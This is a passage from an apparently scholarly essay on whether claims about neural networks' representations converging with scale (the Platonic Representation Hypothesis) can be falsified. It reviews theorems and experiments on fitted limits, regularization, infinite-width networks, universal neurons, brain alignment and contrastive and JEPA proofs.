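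Such a test can refute the rate or the bound, but the limit alone remains as hard to test as before. If one version of curve A failed, a researcher could keep the limit of 1 and propose a smaller exponent. Any estimate of the limit also depends on the family of curves the researcher chose to fit.

### A fitted limit for video and text

Zhu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Reflections*, fitted a curve of this kind to real similarity scores. They compared vision models with a language model, Gemma 2, on 1,024 short videos, each with ten captions by different people. Their variables were the number of frames, $n_f$, and of captions, $n_c$, that they gave to models already trained:

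$$\text{score} = S_\infty - \left(C_f\, n_f^{-\alpha} + C_c\, n_c^{-\beta}\right).$$

The fitted limit $S_\infty$ was about 0.41 for VideoMAEv2, a video model, and 0.37 for DINOv2, an image model. The formula accounted for 98% of the variation in VideoMAEv2's scores and more than 99% of the variation in DINOv2's.

These limits are better supported than a limit in model size would be, because the terms shrink quickly. With the fitted values for VideoMAEv2, 80 frames and ten captions give a score of 0.398, so extrapolating to the limit adds only about 0.01. But each limit describes what happens as one pair of models gets more input, and does not show what larger models would score.

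Huh and colleagues could not interpret their top alignment score of 0.16. Zhu and colleagues more than doubled it without retraining any model, which means that much of the shortfall came from showing the models only one image and one caption. A claim about the limit of alignment as models grow therefore has to hold the inputs fixed, because the limit could differ for each choice of inputs.

### The cap on shared information

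Huh and colleagues expect similarity to approach a limit below 1. They suggest that each model's capacity and the mutual information of the two inputs may limit it. Mutual information measures how much one input reveals about the other, and a caption leaves out much of what is in a photograph. If capacity stops mattering as models grow, the information the two modalities share would set the limit.

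The suggestion is plausible, but it makes the limit claim harder to test unless someone measures the cap separately. If scores levelled off at 0.20, a defender could say that captions and photographs share only that much information, and could say the same if they levelled off at 0.40. Huh and colleagues also give no way to convert between mutual information, which is measured in bits, and neighbour overlap, which is measured as a share of neighbours.

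A result from Zhu and colleagues suggests that no simple conversion exists. For a second set of videos, they had a language model split each long caption into ten short ones. The ten short captions could score higher than the original, even though the model never saw the video and so couldn't add information about it. The score evidently depends on how the text presents information as well as how much it contains.

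In an artificial setting, researchers can calculate the ceiling without using the trend. In *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built pairs of synthetic languages in which several levels of rules expand a single symbol into a sentence. The two languages share the upper rules, which stand for meaning, and differ in the lower ones, which stand for vocabulary and surface grammar. A sentence and its translation have the same upper structure.

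For such languages, the best possible algorithm for predicting the next word is belief propagation, which works up from the words seen so far to the abstract symbols behind them, then back down to the next word. Doshi and colleagues assumed that each layer of a network stores one step of this calculation, which let them compute how similar the representations of a sentence and its translation should be. Similarity peaks in the middle layers but is still imperfect there, because those layers must also carry the language-specific details needed to produce the next word. The peak is lower when the languages share fewer levels of rules.

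Transformers trained on these languages roughly matched the calculation, even when a separate network learned each language. Similarity also rose with the amount of training data. In the theory, this happens because a network with few examples learns only the lowest rules, and similarity appears once the network reaches the first level the languages share.

An independently derived cap should work this way, but the calculation did involve some adjustment. Doshi and colleagues had to choose how quickly a layer discards information that is no longer needed, and they chose a value that brought the theory closer to the trained networks. They report that the choice doesn't affect the qualitative findings. More seriously, nobody has a complete set of rules for real captions and photographs, so this method can't yet show whether 0.16 is near the cap or far below it.

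### Unlimited data and the linear autoencoder

A theory can give precise predictions about a limit when it specifies the learner and which quantity grows. Shi and colleagues prove one such result for a linear autoencoder, a simple network that compresses an input $x$ into a shorter vector $Ex$, the representation, and then reconstructs the input as $WEx$. Training adjusts the weight matrices $E$ and $W$ to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible.

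The accuracy depends only on the product $WE$. If the encoder doubles one coordinate and the decoder halves it, the reconstruction is unchanged but the representation is stretched. In the simplest case, the encoder multiplies a coordinate by $e$ and the decoder multiplies it by $w$, so a perfect reconstruction needs only $ew = 1$. Infinitely many pairs of numbers satisfy this, and they all fit any data equally well.

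The starting weights make the choice. When training proceeds in infinitely small steps, the difference $c = e^2 - w^2$ never changes from its initial value. At the end $w = 1/e$, so $e^2 - 1/e^2 = c$, which gives

$$e^2 = \frac{c + \sqrt{c^2+4}}{2}.$$

A run that starts with $c = 0$ ends with $e = 1$, and one that starts with $c = 3.75$ ends with $e = 2$. Suppose the inputs place an orange 1 unit from an apple along the first coordinate and a lemon 1.5 units from it along the second. If one run stretches neither coordinate, the orange is the apple's nearest neighbour. If another run stretches only the first coordinate, by a factor of 2, the orange moves to a distance of 2 and the lemon becomes the nearest. Both runs reconstruct all three fruits perfectly.

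Shi and colleagues prove that two runs from independent random starts almost surely end with a CKA below 1, however much data they have. They also trained many pairs of runs, with tolerances for neighbours, distances and CKA set in advance. With no regularizer (a term in training that favours some weights over others), 0 of 48 pairs agreed on any measure at each finite sample size, and 0 of 500 agreed when the exact distribution replaced the sample, which amounts to unlimited data. The theorem doesn't bound how far below 1 the CKA must be, so they chose the tolerance of 0.01 themselves.

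Adding weight decay, a regularizer that penalises large weights, made runs agree reliably from 4,096 training examples upwards. For a given product $ew$, the sum $e^2 + w^2$ is smallest when $e$ and $w$ are equal, so the starting weights no longer determine how the product is split between the two. Starting from very small weights, or forcing the decoder to mirror the encoder, had the same effect.

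Here the amount of data grows while the network's size stays fixed, and every run is trained until its error is as low as it can go. The claim that representations agree on distances given enough data is then true for training with a regularizer and false for training without one. Under both procedures, runs meet the weaker criterion of agreeing on which directions in the data the representation keeps. Huh and colleagues list weight decay among the things that could push networks towards simple solutions, so the result fits their explanation better than it fits an unconditional claim of convergence.

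Larger networks only partly followed the theory. Shi and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-5m, a version of CIFAR-10 with about five million pictures, and compared the inputs to the final linear layer. With weight decay and 250,000 images, all 96 pairs of runs agreed on both distances and neighbours. Without weight decay, all 96 pairs still agreed on neighbours, contrary to the theory's prediction. The starting weights did affect distances in these networks, but too little to change which images were neighbours.

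### Different objectives and the order of distances

In the second theorem, Shi and colleagues consider two contrastive learners with different training objectives. Contrastive learners learn to tell inputs that occur together from inputs paired at random. Both are trained on examples generated from the same true table of similarities over a finite set of inputs, but one minimises a standard loss called InfoNCE and the other minimises a spectral contrastive loss.

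With unlimited data, the InfoNCE learner recovers the true table. The spectral learner recovers a distorted version, in which a true squared distance $D$ becomes

$$g(D) = 2\left(1 - e^{-D/(2t)}\right),$$

where $t$ is a fixed constant of the model, called the temperature. With $t = 0.5$, squared distances of 0.5, 1 and 2 become 0.79, 1.26 and 1.73. Their order is the same, but the largest is now 2.2 times the smallest instead of 4 times. As data grows, the two learners therefore come to agree on the order of all distances, and so on every set of neighbours and every spanning tree, while their CKA tends to a value below 1.

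The theory also predicts how much data agreement on the order requires. Random error in each learner's estimates shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. Two runs disagree when the error reverses a close call, such as two distances that are almost equal in the true table. For two runs with the same objective, the required sample size is approximately

$$N^* \approx \frac{z^2}{\rho^2},$$

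where $\rho$ is the size of the closest call relative to the error from a single example, and $z$ depends on how often the runs must agree. For agreement in 90% of pairs, $z$ is about 1.6. If the closest gap is half as wide, the runs need four times as much data.

For their experiment with the two objectives, Shi and colleagues predicted that at $2^{33.75}$ examples (about 14 billion), 90% of pairs would agree on the order of all 28 distances among eight inputs. None of the 96 pairs agreed at any size up to $2^{28}$ (about 270 million), and 94 agreed at $2^{34}$ (about 17 billion). At the largest size, $2^{40}$, the distances themselves still differed by the amount the theorem gives for the limit. The prediction added a specific scale to a claim about the limit, so the experiment could have contradicted it.

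This is also a limit in data, and it does not involve network width or training time. For this result, Shi and colleagues computed the exact minimum of each loss instead of training networks. Their trained CIFAR-5m networks, which fall outside the theorem's assumptions, behaved differently. With 500,000 images, the networks in all 64 pairs trained with the two objectives differed even in their neighbours. Undoing the best-fitting distortion of this order-preserving kind removed only 15% of the mismatch left after rescaling and shifting, whereas the theorem predicts that it would remove all of it.

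The theorem matters for the PRH because Huh and colleagues used the same idealised InfoNCE learner in their proof. The PRH claims convergence across objectives, but in this model changing the objective is enough to leave the distances permanently different, so only the weaker claim about order holds.

Agreement also doesn't emerge for all pairs of inputs at once. Shi and colleagues show that the information one example carries about a pair of inputs falls off exponentially with the squared distance between them, because distant inputs rarely occur together. Agreement about distant inputs should therefore need far more data than agreement about near ones. However, a prediction they drew from this result failed in trained networks, so it may not help explain why similarity is easier to find among neighbours.

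### Infinitely wide networks

Width, the number of neurons in each layer, can also grow without bound. Simon and colleagues compare this limit to the ideal gas law, which physicists derive for infinitely many particles but which accurately describes real, finite amounts of gas. The behavior of an infinitely wide network depends on how its initial weights shrink as the width grows.

If the weights shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the width, the network enters the "lazy" regime. Training changes its output but barely changes its hidden-layer representations from their random initial state. Two such networks of the same design would have the same kernel, because each entry averages over infinitely many random neurons. Their similarity would therefore tend to 1 even though neither had learned a representation.

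If the final layer's weights shrink in proportion to one over the width itself, the representations do change during training, and the network is in the "rich" or feature-learning regime. *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2022) derives equations for how the kernels evolve in this regime, so the theory predicts both the shared endpoint and the path towards it. In the paper's experiments, image networks of different widths trained on CIFAR followed nearly the same path.

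Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, tested the idea on larger tasks. They call a property consistent if, beyond some width, its values all lie within a small interval with high probability. This is close to a limit claim for a single tolerance. As width increased, the CKA between each network's kernel and that of the widest network rose towards 1, and the networks' predictions on individual test inputs came to agree.

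The width required depended on the task. About 128 channels per layer were enough for one pass through CIFAR-5m, and about 512 for four passes through ImageNet. Language models needed a width of about 4,000 for one pass through a set of Wikipedia articles. People use all these widths in practice, so the limit can describe real networks. Earlier theory also predicts that the variation due to random starting weights shrinks in proportion to one over the width, so doubling the width should halve it, which an experiment can check.

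Consistency across widths weakened during training. On the harder tasks, narrow networks performed like the wide ones at first and then fell behind, so the width needed to match the limit grew with training time. Averaging the outputs of many narrow networks did not match a single wide one, so random variation explained only part of the gap. When Vyas and colleagues trained on the same data repeatedly, error on the training set did not settle to a common value even at the largest widths they tried. They used the widest network they could train as a stand-in for an infinite one, but its behavior might still change with more width.

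This limit is much narrower than the PRH because it covers only networks of one design that learn one task from the same kind of data. It supports convergence across random initializations and widths but provides no evidence about convergence between images and text.

### Several quantities growing at once

Developers usually increase width, depth, data and training time together, and the limit can depend on how fast each grows relative to the others, so "as scale increases" may not specify a single limit. For example, a hypothetical score could equal $D/(D+N)$, where $D$ is the amount of data and $N$ the number of parameters. This score tends to 1 if $D$ goes to infinity while $N$ stays fixed, and to 0 if $N$ goes to infinity while $D$ stays fixed. If both grow with $D$ always 20 times $N$, it stays at 20/21, or about 0.95.

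Simon and colleagues describe cases where the limit depends on how it is taken. When theorists make a network infinitely deep, they must shrink each layer's contribution, and two ways of doing so lead to qualitatively different solutions in transformers. Nobody yet knows which limit is more important to study. When data and model size grow together, some limits also depend on the ratio between them. The usual method for training large models most efficiently increases data in proportion to parameters, so a limit that holds the data fixed may not describe it.

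Training time can also change a trend. *Contextures* (2025) presents a theory of representation learning that identifies the best possible representation mathematically, so it can be compared with what a network learns. In experiments, the similarity between the two was very high but stopped rising once networks were wide and deep enough. With three layers, it peaked at a width of 512 and then fell. *Contextures* suggests that larger networks are harder to train, so they are further from their optimum after the same number of steps. If so, training them for longer might remove the decline.

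Increasing one quantity, such as data, can also leave an error that only increasing another, such as width, can remove. Shi and colleagues prove that when a representation has too few coordinates to express the true similarities, the error in its distances can't fall below a positive minimum, however much data or training is used. A model with this limit can't fully match a wider, accurate one, although two equally narrow models might still match each other.

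### The Discretization Hypothesis

The use of infinite limits rests on the belief, which Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis, that most practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinitely large models. They compare this to solving a partial differential equation numerically, where a computer divides continuous space and time into small steps, and smaller steps reduce the error. Width and depth would take the place of space and time, and data, batch size and learning rate might also fit the analogy.

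They acknowledge that nobody has made the hypothesis precise or proved it. They take it to mean that finite size typically makes a network perform worse while saving data, time, memory and computation. They say that showing finite size brings "a general benefit that cannot be achieved any other way" would falsify it.

A stated condition for falsification is more than most convergence claims offer, but this one is hard to meet. Vyas and colleagues found that wider networks can lose their advantage when training repeats the same data, which might look like a benefit of being small. A defender could reply that the benefit isn't general, or that stopping the wide network's training earlier would achieve the same thing. Ruling out every "other way" to get the benefit requires proving that no such method exists, which no finite number of failed attempts can do. Fixing a list of allowed alternatives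 in advance would make the test practical.

The Discretization Hypothesis doesn't imply the PRH. Each family of networks could approximate its own infinite model, with image models approaching one and language models another. The hypothesis would make each family's limit informative about real networks, but it wouldn't determine whether those limits coincide.

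## Claims about a statistical tendency

A tendency claim is a claim that similarity rises on average with scale or capability over a named population of model pairs. It is weaker than a limit claim because it leaves open where the rise ends. Most of the evidence for convergence has this form. The trend among Huh and colleagues' 78 vision models, for example, doesn't mean that every pair of competent models was more similar than every pair of weak ones.

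One exception therefore can't refute a tendency claim, just as one ninety-year-old smoker doesn't refute the claim that smoking shortens lives on average.

### How an average can be refuted

No finite series of observations can strictly contradict a statement about probability. Even a fair coin could land heads a hundred times in a row. Popper accepted this in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, but argued that scientists can make such statements refutable by adopting a methodological rule. They decide in advance which results are improbable enough to treat as forbidden, and they reject the statement if an experiment reproducibly produces such results. Without a rule fixed beforehand, a defender can attribute any result to chance.

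Suppose someone claims that in at least 80% of model families, the largest member is more similar to a given vision model than the smallest member is. A researcher could plan to test 20 independent families and reject the claim if similarity rises in 11 or fewer. If the claim is true, this rule rejects it at most about 1% of the time. If rises and falls are equally likely, the rule rejects the claim about 75% of the time.

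The claim also needs a minimum size. Let $\bar s(N)$ be the average similarity score, calibrated for chance, of pairs in the population whose models have $N$ parameters. The bare claim that $\bar s$ rises is compatible with a rise too small to measure, so a flat result doesn't refute it. A refutable version might be

$$\bar s(10N) - \bar s(N) \ge 0.02 \quad\text{for } N \text{ between } 10^8 \text{ and } 10^{10}.$$

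An experiment precise enough to show that the rise is smaller than 0.02 would contradict this.

### Networks that learn group operations

Olah and colleagues' claim that analogous features and circuits form across models can be read as applying to every model or, more loosely, to a population of models. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) distinguished strong universality, in which all models trained in similar ways develop the same features and circuits, from weak universality, in which models follow common principles but each implements them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits.

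They tested both on small networks that learned to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as the group of all 120 ways to reorder five objects. Given two reorderings, $a$ and $b$, the network must output the single reordering, $c$, that has the same effect as doing both.

Mathematicians can replace each element of a group with a matrix, so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. Each group has a fixed list of basic ways to do this, called irreducible representations, or irreps. (The word "representation" here has nothing to do with a network's vectors.) Chughtai and colleagues found that the networks store the matrices for $a$ and $b$, multiply them, and then score each candidate answer $c$ by how well its own matrix matches the product. For addition on a clock face with $n$ hours, the matrices are rotations, and the score is

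$$2\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{n}\right),$$

which is highest when $c$ is the correct sum. Each irrep has its own value of $k$, and a network can add up the scores from several irreps.

They trained two kinds of network on seven groups, with four random seeds each, and reported that all the networks used this algorithm, but that different seeds led to different irreps. In 50 further runs on the reorderings of five objects, most networks used two irreps and some used more. Two of the irreps were common, three appeared less often, and one never appeared. These differences refute strong universality, which is a claim about all similarly trained models, but they don't refute weak universality.

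The counts from the 50 runs also suggest a claim about a tendency. Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to learn irreps with smaller matrices more readily than those with larger ones, which was false as a strict rule but roughly true as a matter of probability. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) has since given a theory of how training leads networks to irreps. Which irreps they learn, and how often, is still unexplained. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists deriving these probabilities from a network's width and the strength of its weight decay as an open problem. A solution would predict the counts in another 50 runs and could be falsified by them.

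Weak universality soon faced challenges too. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes two of them. Stander and colleagues analyzed networks trained on permutations under identical conditions and found a different algorithm. Zhong and colleagues reported that networks learn modular addition in two ways, which they named Clock and Pizza. A Clock circuit adds the angles of two points on a circle, while a Pizza circuit averages the points.

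McCracken and colleagues responded with a more abstract algorithm that covers all these cases. Each neuron narrows the answer down to a set of regularly spaced candidates, and several such sets together leave only one. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and of 10 when divided by 13 is 10. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) then examined trained Clock and Pizza networks, including two that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both kinds, the first-layer activity for a given frequency formed the same disc, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variation, which removed the supposed counterexample. However, in a network that received its two inputs side by side, instead of added together, the activity formed a torus (the surface of a doughnut) and varied along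 four dimensions.

Rescuing the claim with a more abstract description makes it harder to falsify, because fewer possible networks would fail to fit. McCracken and colleagues partly make up for this by predicting that, in networks with more than one hidden layer or with trainable input vectors, the number of distinct frequencies should grow only with the logarithm of $n$. Their counts closely followed a logarithmic curve as $n$ varied over several orders of magnitude.

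### Universal neurons and shared features

Language models offer a harder test because nobody knows in advance which features they should learn. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seeds in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each other model whose activity correlated most closely with it over 100 million tokens. They then subtracted the best correlation found after randomly mixing the other model's neurons, and called a neuron universal if the average excess was above 0.5.

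Only 1 to 5% of neurons qualified as universal. Many of these had clear roles, such as responding when the previous token contained a comma or when the text was medical. Gurnee and colleagues kept the architecture and data the same to make universality as likely as possible, so the share would probably be lower among more varied models.

Model size alone does not explain how the share of universal neurons varies. Within GPT-2, the share was lower in the medium model (1.23%) than in the small one (4.16%). But Pythia-160M, a model from another family that is close in size to the small GPT-2, had a share of only 1.26%.

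Gurnee and colleagues say that there is "no principled threshold" for calling a neuron universal. In a follow-up on five small GPT-2 models, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, tried three thresholds at successive stages of training:

| Excess correlation required | After 100,000 steps | After 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 9.58% | 11.33% |
| 0.5 | 4.74% | 5.71% |
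| 0.6 | 2.00% | 2.41% |

The threshold changes the share almost fivefold but doesn't affect the direction of the trend. Switching off the universal neurons changed the models' predictions far more than switching off all the others. Models can therefore have few matching neurons and still be substantially alike in the parts that most affect their output. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) similarly found that large-scale structure recurred across four seeds of a small language model, while details differed for unknown reasons.

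Matching single neurons may miss features that are spread over many neurons. Sparse autoencoders are supposed to recover those features, but their results depend on the random seed used in training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with different seeds on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, and only 30% of the features recurred. Since the model was the same each time, the disagreement came from the measurement method.

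Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. The features that rarely reappeared still spanned much the same region of the layer's space in every run, so the autoencoders seem to have divided a shared region differently. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) studied transcoders, a related tool that imitates what a layer computes, on a layer of Gemma 3 4B. Under most settings, more than half of the features that recurred across seeds were the model's own neurons. A feature can therefore recur because every transcoder is trained on the same neurons, and this gives no reason to expect the feature in another model.

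Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained one dictionary of features for four language models from different developers, each with about a billion parameters. This shared dictionary kept 96.6% of the explained variance that separate dictionaries achieved. However, the training procedure rewarded features that worked in all four models, and Ognev and colleagues claim only that such a dictionary can be learned for the models they tested. Because the models were all about the same size, the experiment also can't show a trend with model size.

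### Size and capability in a controlled experiment

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) tested the effect of size under much tighter control. It used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with five random seeds for each size. For each size, it measured how much the next-token probabilities differed between seeds, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

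During training, the models first converged as they learned how common each word is. Between about 256 and 2,000 steps, they diverged as each began to use context in its own way. They then slowly reconverged, with larger models doing so faster. The smallest models ended training about as far apart as they had started.

The size trend supports a claim about a tendency in this population of models. But the models' predictions improved throughout, so they became more capable even during the phase when they diverged. A convergence claim can therefore hold for size but fail for capability.

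The average also depends on the inputs. Predictions of frequent words converged reliably, but predictions of rare words ended further apart than they began. Fehlauer and colleagues measured outputs, so their result is only indirect evidence about representations. Two networks can make the same prediction from different internal vectors.

### Accidental regularities and shared causes

A trend can be real among existing models without being a law. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), the philosopher Nelson Goodman distinguished lawlike generalisations from accidental ones by whether the examined cases give any reason to expect the same of unexamined ones. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity is some reason to think that other pieces do, whereas finding that one man in a room is a third son is no reason to think that the others are.

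Existing models resemble one another for reasons that might not apply to other models. Many learn from the same web pages, use the transformer architecture and run on similar chips. Huh and colleagues acknowledge, under the heading of sociological bias, that researchers often try to build systems that mimic human reasoning, which could make models converge on human-like representations "even if other kinds of intelligence are in fact possible". They also mention the "hardware lottery", Sara Hooker's term for how ideas succeed partly because they suit the available machines.

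Common causes could explain why similarity grows with scale, as well as why models are similar at all, because the causes can grow with scale too. Suppose that developers draw their training data at random from the same pool of web pages. If two small models each use 1% of the pool, about 1% of each model's data will also be in the other's, while for two large models that each use 60%, the overlap will be about 60%. Similarity could then rise with scale purely because larger data sets have more in common.

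An experimenter could test this by varying the shared factors. For example, they could train small and large models on two datasets that have no items in common and come from different kinds of sources, then check whether models trained on different datasets still become more similar as their size increases. If they didn't, the trend would probably be limited to models trained on the same web data. If the trend persisted, and also held for architectures other than transformers, there would be more reason to expect it in models not yet built. Researchers' preferences are the hardest factor to vary, but testing designs that the field has abandoned would be a start.

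Chen and Bonner (2024), in *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation*, carried out part of such a programme for vision. They put together three sets of trained networks: 20 that differed only in their random seeds, 19 with different architectures, and 9 with the same architecture but different training tasks. They split each network's activity into principal components, which are independent directions of variation, and got more than 200,000 in total. A component's universality score was how accurately, on average, a linear formula could predict it from the other networks.

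In all three sets, most components scored near 0, meaning they were specific to one network, and a small group scored near 1. So some shared structure persists across deliberate changes of architecture and task, which a quirk of one architecture or task would not explain. However, none of the three sets deliberately varied the training data, and the comparison did not cover scale. Untrained networks also had some universal components, which come from the statistics of the images and require no learning.

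### The small number of independent models

Even a well-defined population may contain too few independent cases for a test like the one with 20 families. Developers usually release a model family in only a few sizes. Three sizes can be ranked by similarity in six ways, so if size had no effect, similarity would still rise at every step from the smallest model to the largest one time in six. The chance is 1 in 24 with four sizes and 1 in 120 with five.

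Adding model families strengthens the evidence only if the families are independent. With three independent families of three sizes each, alignment would rise with size in every family by chance once in 216 times. But one of the three language families in the original PRH comparison, OpenLLaMA, is a reproduction of another, LLaMA. All three were also compared with the same vision models using the same captions, so any quirk of the captions that favoured larger language models would have pushed every family in the same direction.

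Counting pairs exaggerates the evidence further. The 78 vision models form 3,003 pairs, but one unusual model affects the scores of all 77 pairs it belongs to.

A standard formula shows how much dependence can matter. Suppose that $n$ families each provide an estimate of the trend, that the estimates are equally precise, and that any two of them have a correlation of $\rho$. Their average is then only as precise as the average of

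$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent estimates. With 12 families and a correlation of 0.5, this is about 1.8. Adding more families of the same kind could never bring it above 2. The value of 0.5 is invented, but for any fixed positive correlation there is a similar ceiling, and only models with different origins can raise it.

### World models

A world model predicts how an environment will change in response to actions. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked whether such models converge when they use different image encoders. They kept seven pretrained encoders fixed and trained a small transformer on top of each to predict the next state in five simulated tasks, including navigating a maze and manipulating a rope. During training, they measured the neighbour overlap between each predictor and the best predictor overall,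 which served as the reference.

Predictors built on two rather different vision transformers, SigLIP and MAE, grew more similar to the reference over ten passes through the data in most tasks, but the predictor built on ResNet, an older convolutional design, did not. Poor performance can't fully explain this exception, since the ResNet predictor succeeded 76% of the time in the maze, slightly more often than three predictors from the reference's own family, which were much more similar to the reference.

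After 20 to 50 passes, the vision-transformer group remained closer to the reference than ResNet was, but similarity no longer rose consistently. Li and colleagues also stitched predictors together, with mixed results. When they joined the first half of the MAE predictor to the second half of the SigLIP predictor, the combined predictor solved the maze 72% of the time but never solved a second navigation task.

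The study extends the tendency to a new kind of model, but only for a population of vision transformers early in training. All seven predictors had the same basic design, which is one of the shared causes that a test of whether the tendency is a law would need to vary. The trend is over training time, so it doesn't show what a larger predictor would do.

### Brains

Brains would be valuable evidence because they don't share the models' architecture or hardware, although people did produce the text and photographs the models train on. Chen and Bonner compared their networks with brain scans of eight people looking at 872 photographs. The components that were universal across trained networks were also the ones the scans predicted best. Keeping fewer than ten of these components per network preserved most of its similarity to the brain. The universal components of untrained networks matched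 the brain much less closely, so learning accounts for much of the resemblance.

*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 brain-scan studies published between 2023 and 2025 for evidence that similarity between models and brains increases with scale. Most of these studies score similarity by how accurately a fitted linear formula predicts a person's brain activity from a model's representation of the same text, speech or images. López-Cardona and colleagues reasoned that if models and brains both represent the same reality, larger and more capable models should resemble brains more closely.

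Several of the studies found that accuracy rose with model size. In one, by Antonello and colleagues, it rose with the logarithm of size, so each tenfold increase in size brought the same gain. This claim is specific enough that results from a larger model could contradict it.

The most serious challenge comes from Lin and colleagues, who compared each trained model with an untrained one of the same shape and counted only what the trained model added. They did this because larger models have longer vectors, which give a linear formula more numbers to work with whether or not the model has learned anything. With this correction, the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed. The amount of training data may also matter less than model size. Hosseini and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear, were almost as similar to brains as models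 trained on billions.

López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports the tendency, although scale doesn't fully account for it. Their conclusion is reasonable for raw scores, but Lin and colleagues' control addresses the question more directly than further studies without such a control would. The 25 studies are also not all independent tests, because at least ten used a version of GPT-2 and five used the same collection of brain recordings.

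## Claims true by proof or by definition

Some convergence claims are true by proof or by definition, so no observation can contradict them. A theorem of the form "if two networks meet these conditions, their representations match" is true whatever real networks do. If two networks' representations don't match, at least one of the networks has failed to meet the conditions. Similarly, the claim "all mature models are similar to DINOv2" is true by definition if "mature" means "shares at least two neighbours in ten with DINOv2".

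Experiments can still test whether real networks meet a theorem's conditions, or come close enough for its conclusion to hold approximately. They can also test whether anything fits a definition, and whether the things that fit have anything else in common. If every language model above 10 billion parameters turned out to be mature, that would be a discovery about language models, but it wouldn't follow from the definition.

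### The mutual-information argument

The PRH rests partly on a theorem. Huh and colleagues prove that, in an idealised world, certain contrastive learners arrive at the same kernel in every modality. The argument has five steps:

1. The world is a sequence of separate events, drawn from an unknown probability distribution.
2. Each modality observes events through a fixed one-to-one function. Every event has exactly one photograph and one caption, and no two events share either.
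3. Some observations tend to occur close together in time. Let $P(a,b)$ be the probability that a pair drawn from the same short window consists of $a$ and $b$, and $P(a)$ the probability of $a$ alone.
4. A contrastive learner receives some pairs from the same window and others drawn at random, and learns to tell them apart. With enough data and perfect training, its inner products equal the PMI plus a constant:

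$$\langle f(a), f(b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + c .$$

5. A one-to-one function only renames the events, so photographs occur together exactly as often as their captions do. The PMI table is therefore the same in both modalities, and so is the kernel, apart from the constant.

For example, if apples and oranges each make up 1% of events, random pairing would pair them 0.01% of the time. If they make up 0.03% of the pairs from the same window, their PMI is $\log 3$, or about 1.1, whether the events are counted in photographs or captions.

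Step 4 has its own condition, because not every table of numbers can be a table of inner products. For instance, two vectors of length 1 can't have an inner product of 2. Huh and colleagues show that suitable vectors exist if the world is "smooth enough".

Real captions violate step 2. Suppose that red apples appear with autumn leaves twice as often as chance would give, and green apples half as often. The image model's inner products with "autumn leaves" then differ by $\log 2 - \log\tfrac12$, or about 1.39. If the captions call both fruits "apple", the text model has one vector for both. When the two kinds are equally common, "apple" occurs with autumn leaves 1.25 times as often as chance, a PMI of 0.22. The text model has this same value for both fruits, so no constant can make its entries match the image model's. Random variation in captions also violates step 2, because one event then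 corresponds to several texts.

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the argument strictly holds only for one-to-one observations. It also gives no estimate of how much two kernels differ depending on how much information captions lose. A low score on real captions is therefore not evidence for or against the theorem. The result also depends on the learner, since a contrastive learner with the spectral loss learns different distances even when the other conditions hold.

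### A theorem about paired views

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) proves convergence for another family of learners. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns to give similar vectors to inputs that its designers have paired, such as two captions of one photograph. The version in the proof also "whitens" the vectors, so that each coordinate has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and no two coordinates are correlated. This stops it from giving every input the same vector.

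Suppose that photographs and captions are both one-to-one renderings of the same states of the world, and that the training pairs join the same states in both modalities. Training the two models is then the same optimisation problem with the inputs renamed. If that problem has only one solution, apart from rotations, both models reach it when training succeeds.

The argument depends on there being only one solution. Balestriero and LeCun prove this for whitened JEPAs under a condition called a spectral gap, which means roughly that the pairs favour a definite set of directions over all others. Unlike the PMI argument, their work also bounds the mismatch when the two modalities' pairs differ. The bound grows with that difference and shrinks as the spectral gap widens. In 300 randomly generated worlds, the actual mismatch was never more than 18% of the bound.

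In *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, Li (2026) objects that the most natural kind of pair leaves no gap. If every observation reveals the full state of the world, two observations of one scene show the same state. The pairs then never connect different states, so every whitened assignment of vectors fits them perfectly.

The problem appears even in a world with three equally likely states and one coordinate. One training run could place an apple at 1.22, an orange at −1.22 and a lorry at 0. Another could place the apple and the orange together at 0.71 and the lorry at −1.41. Both solutions have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and both satisfy the training objective perfectly. Yet the two fruits are as far apart as possible in the first and identical in the second. With 60 states and eight coordinates, Li calculates that the perfect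 solutions form a 436-dimensional set, while rotating any one of them covers only 28 dimensions.

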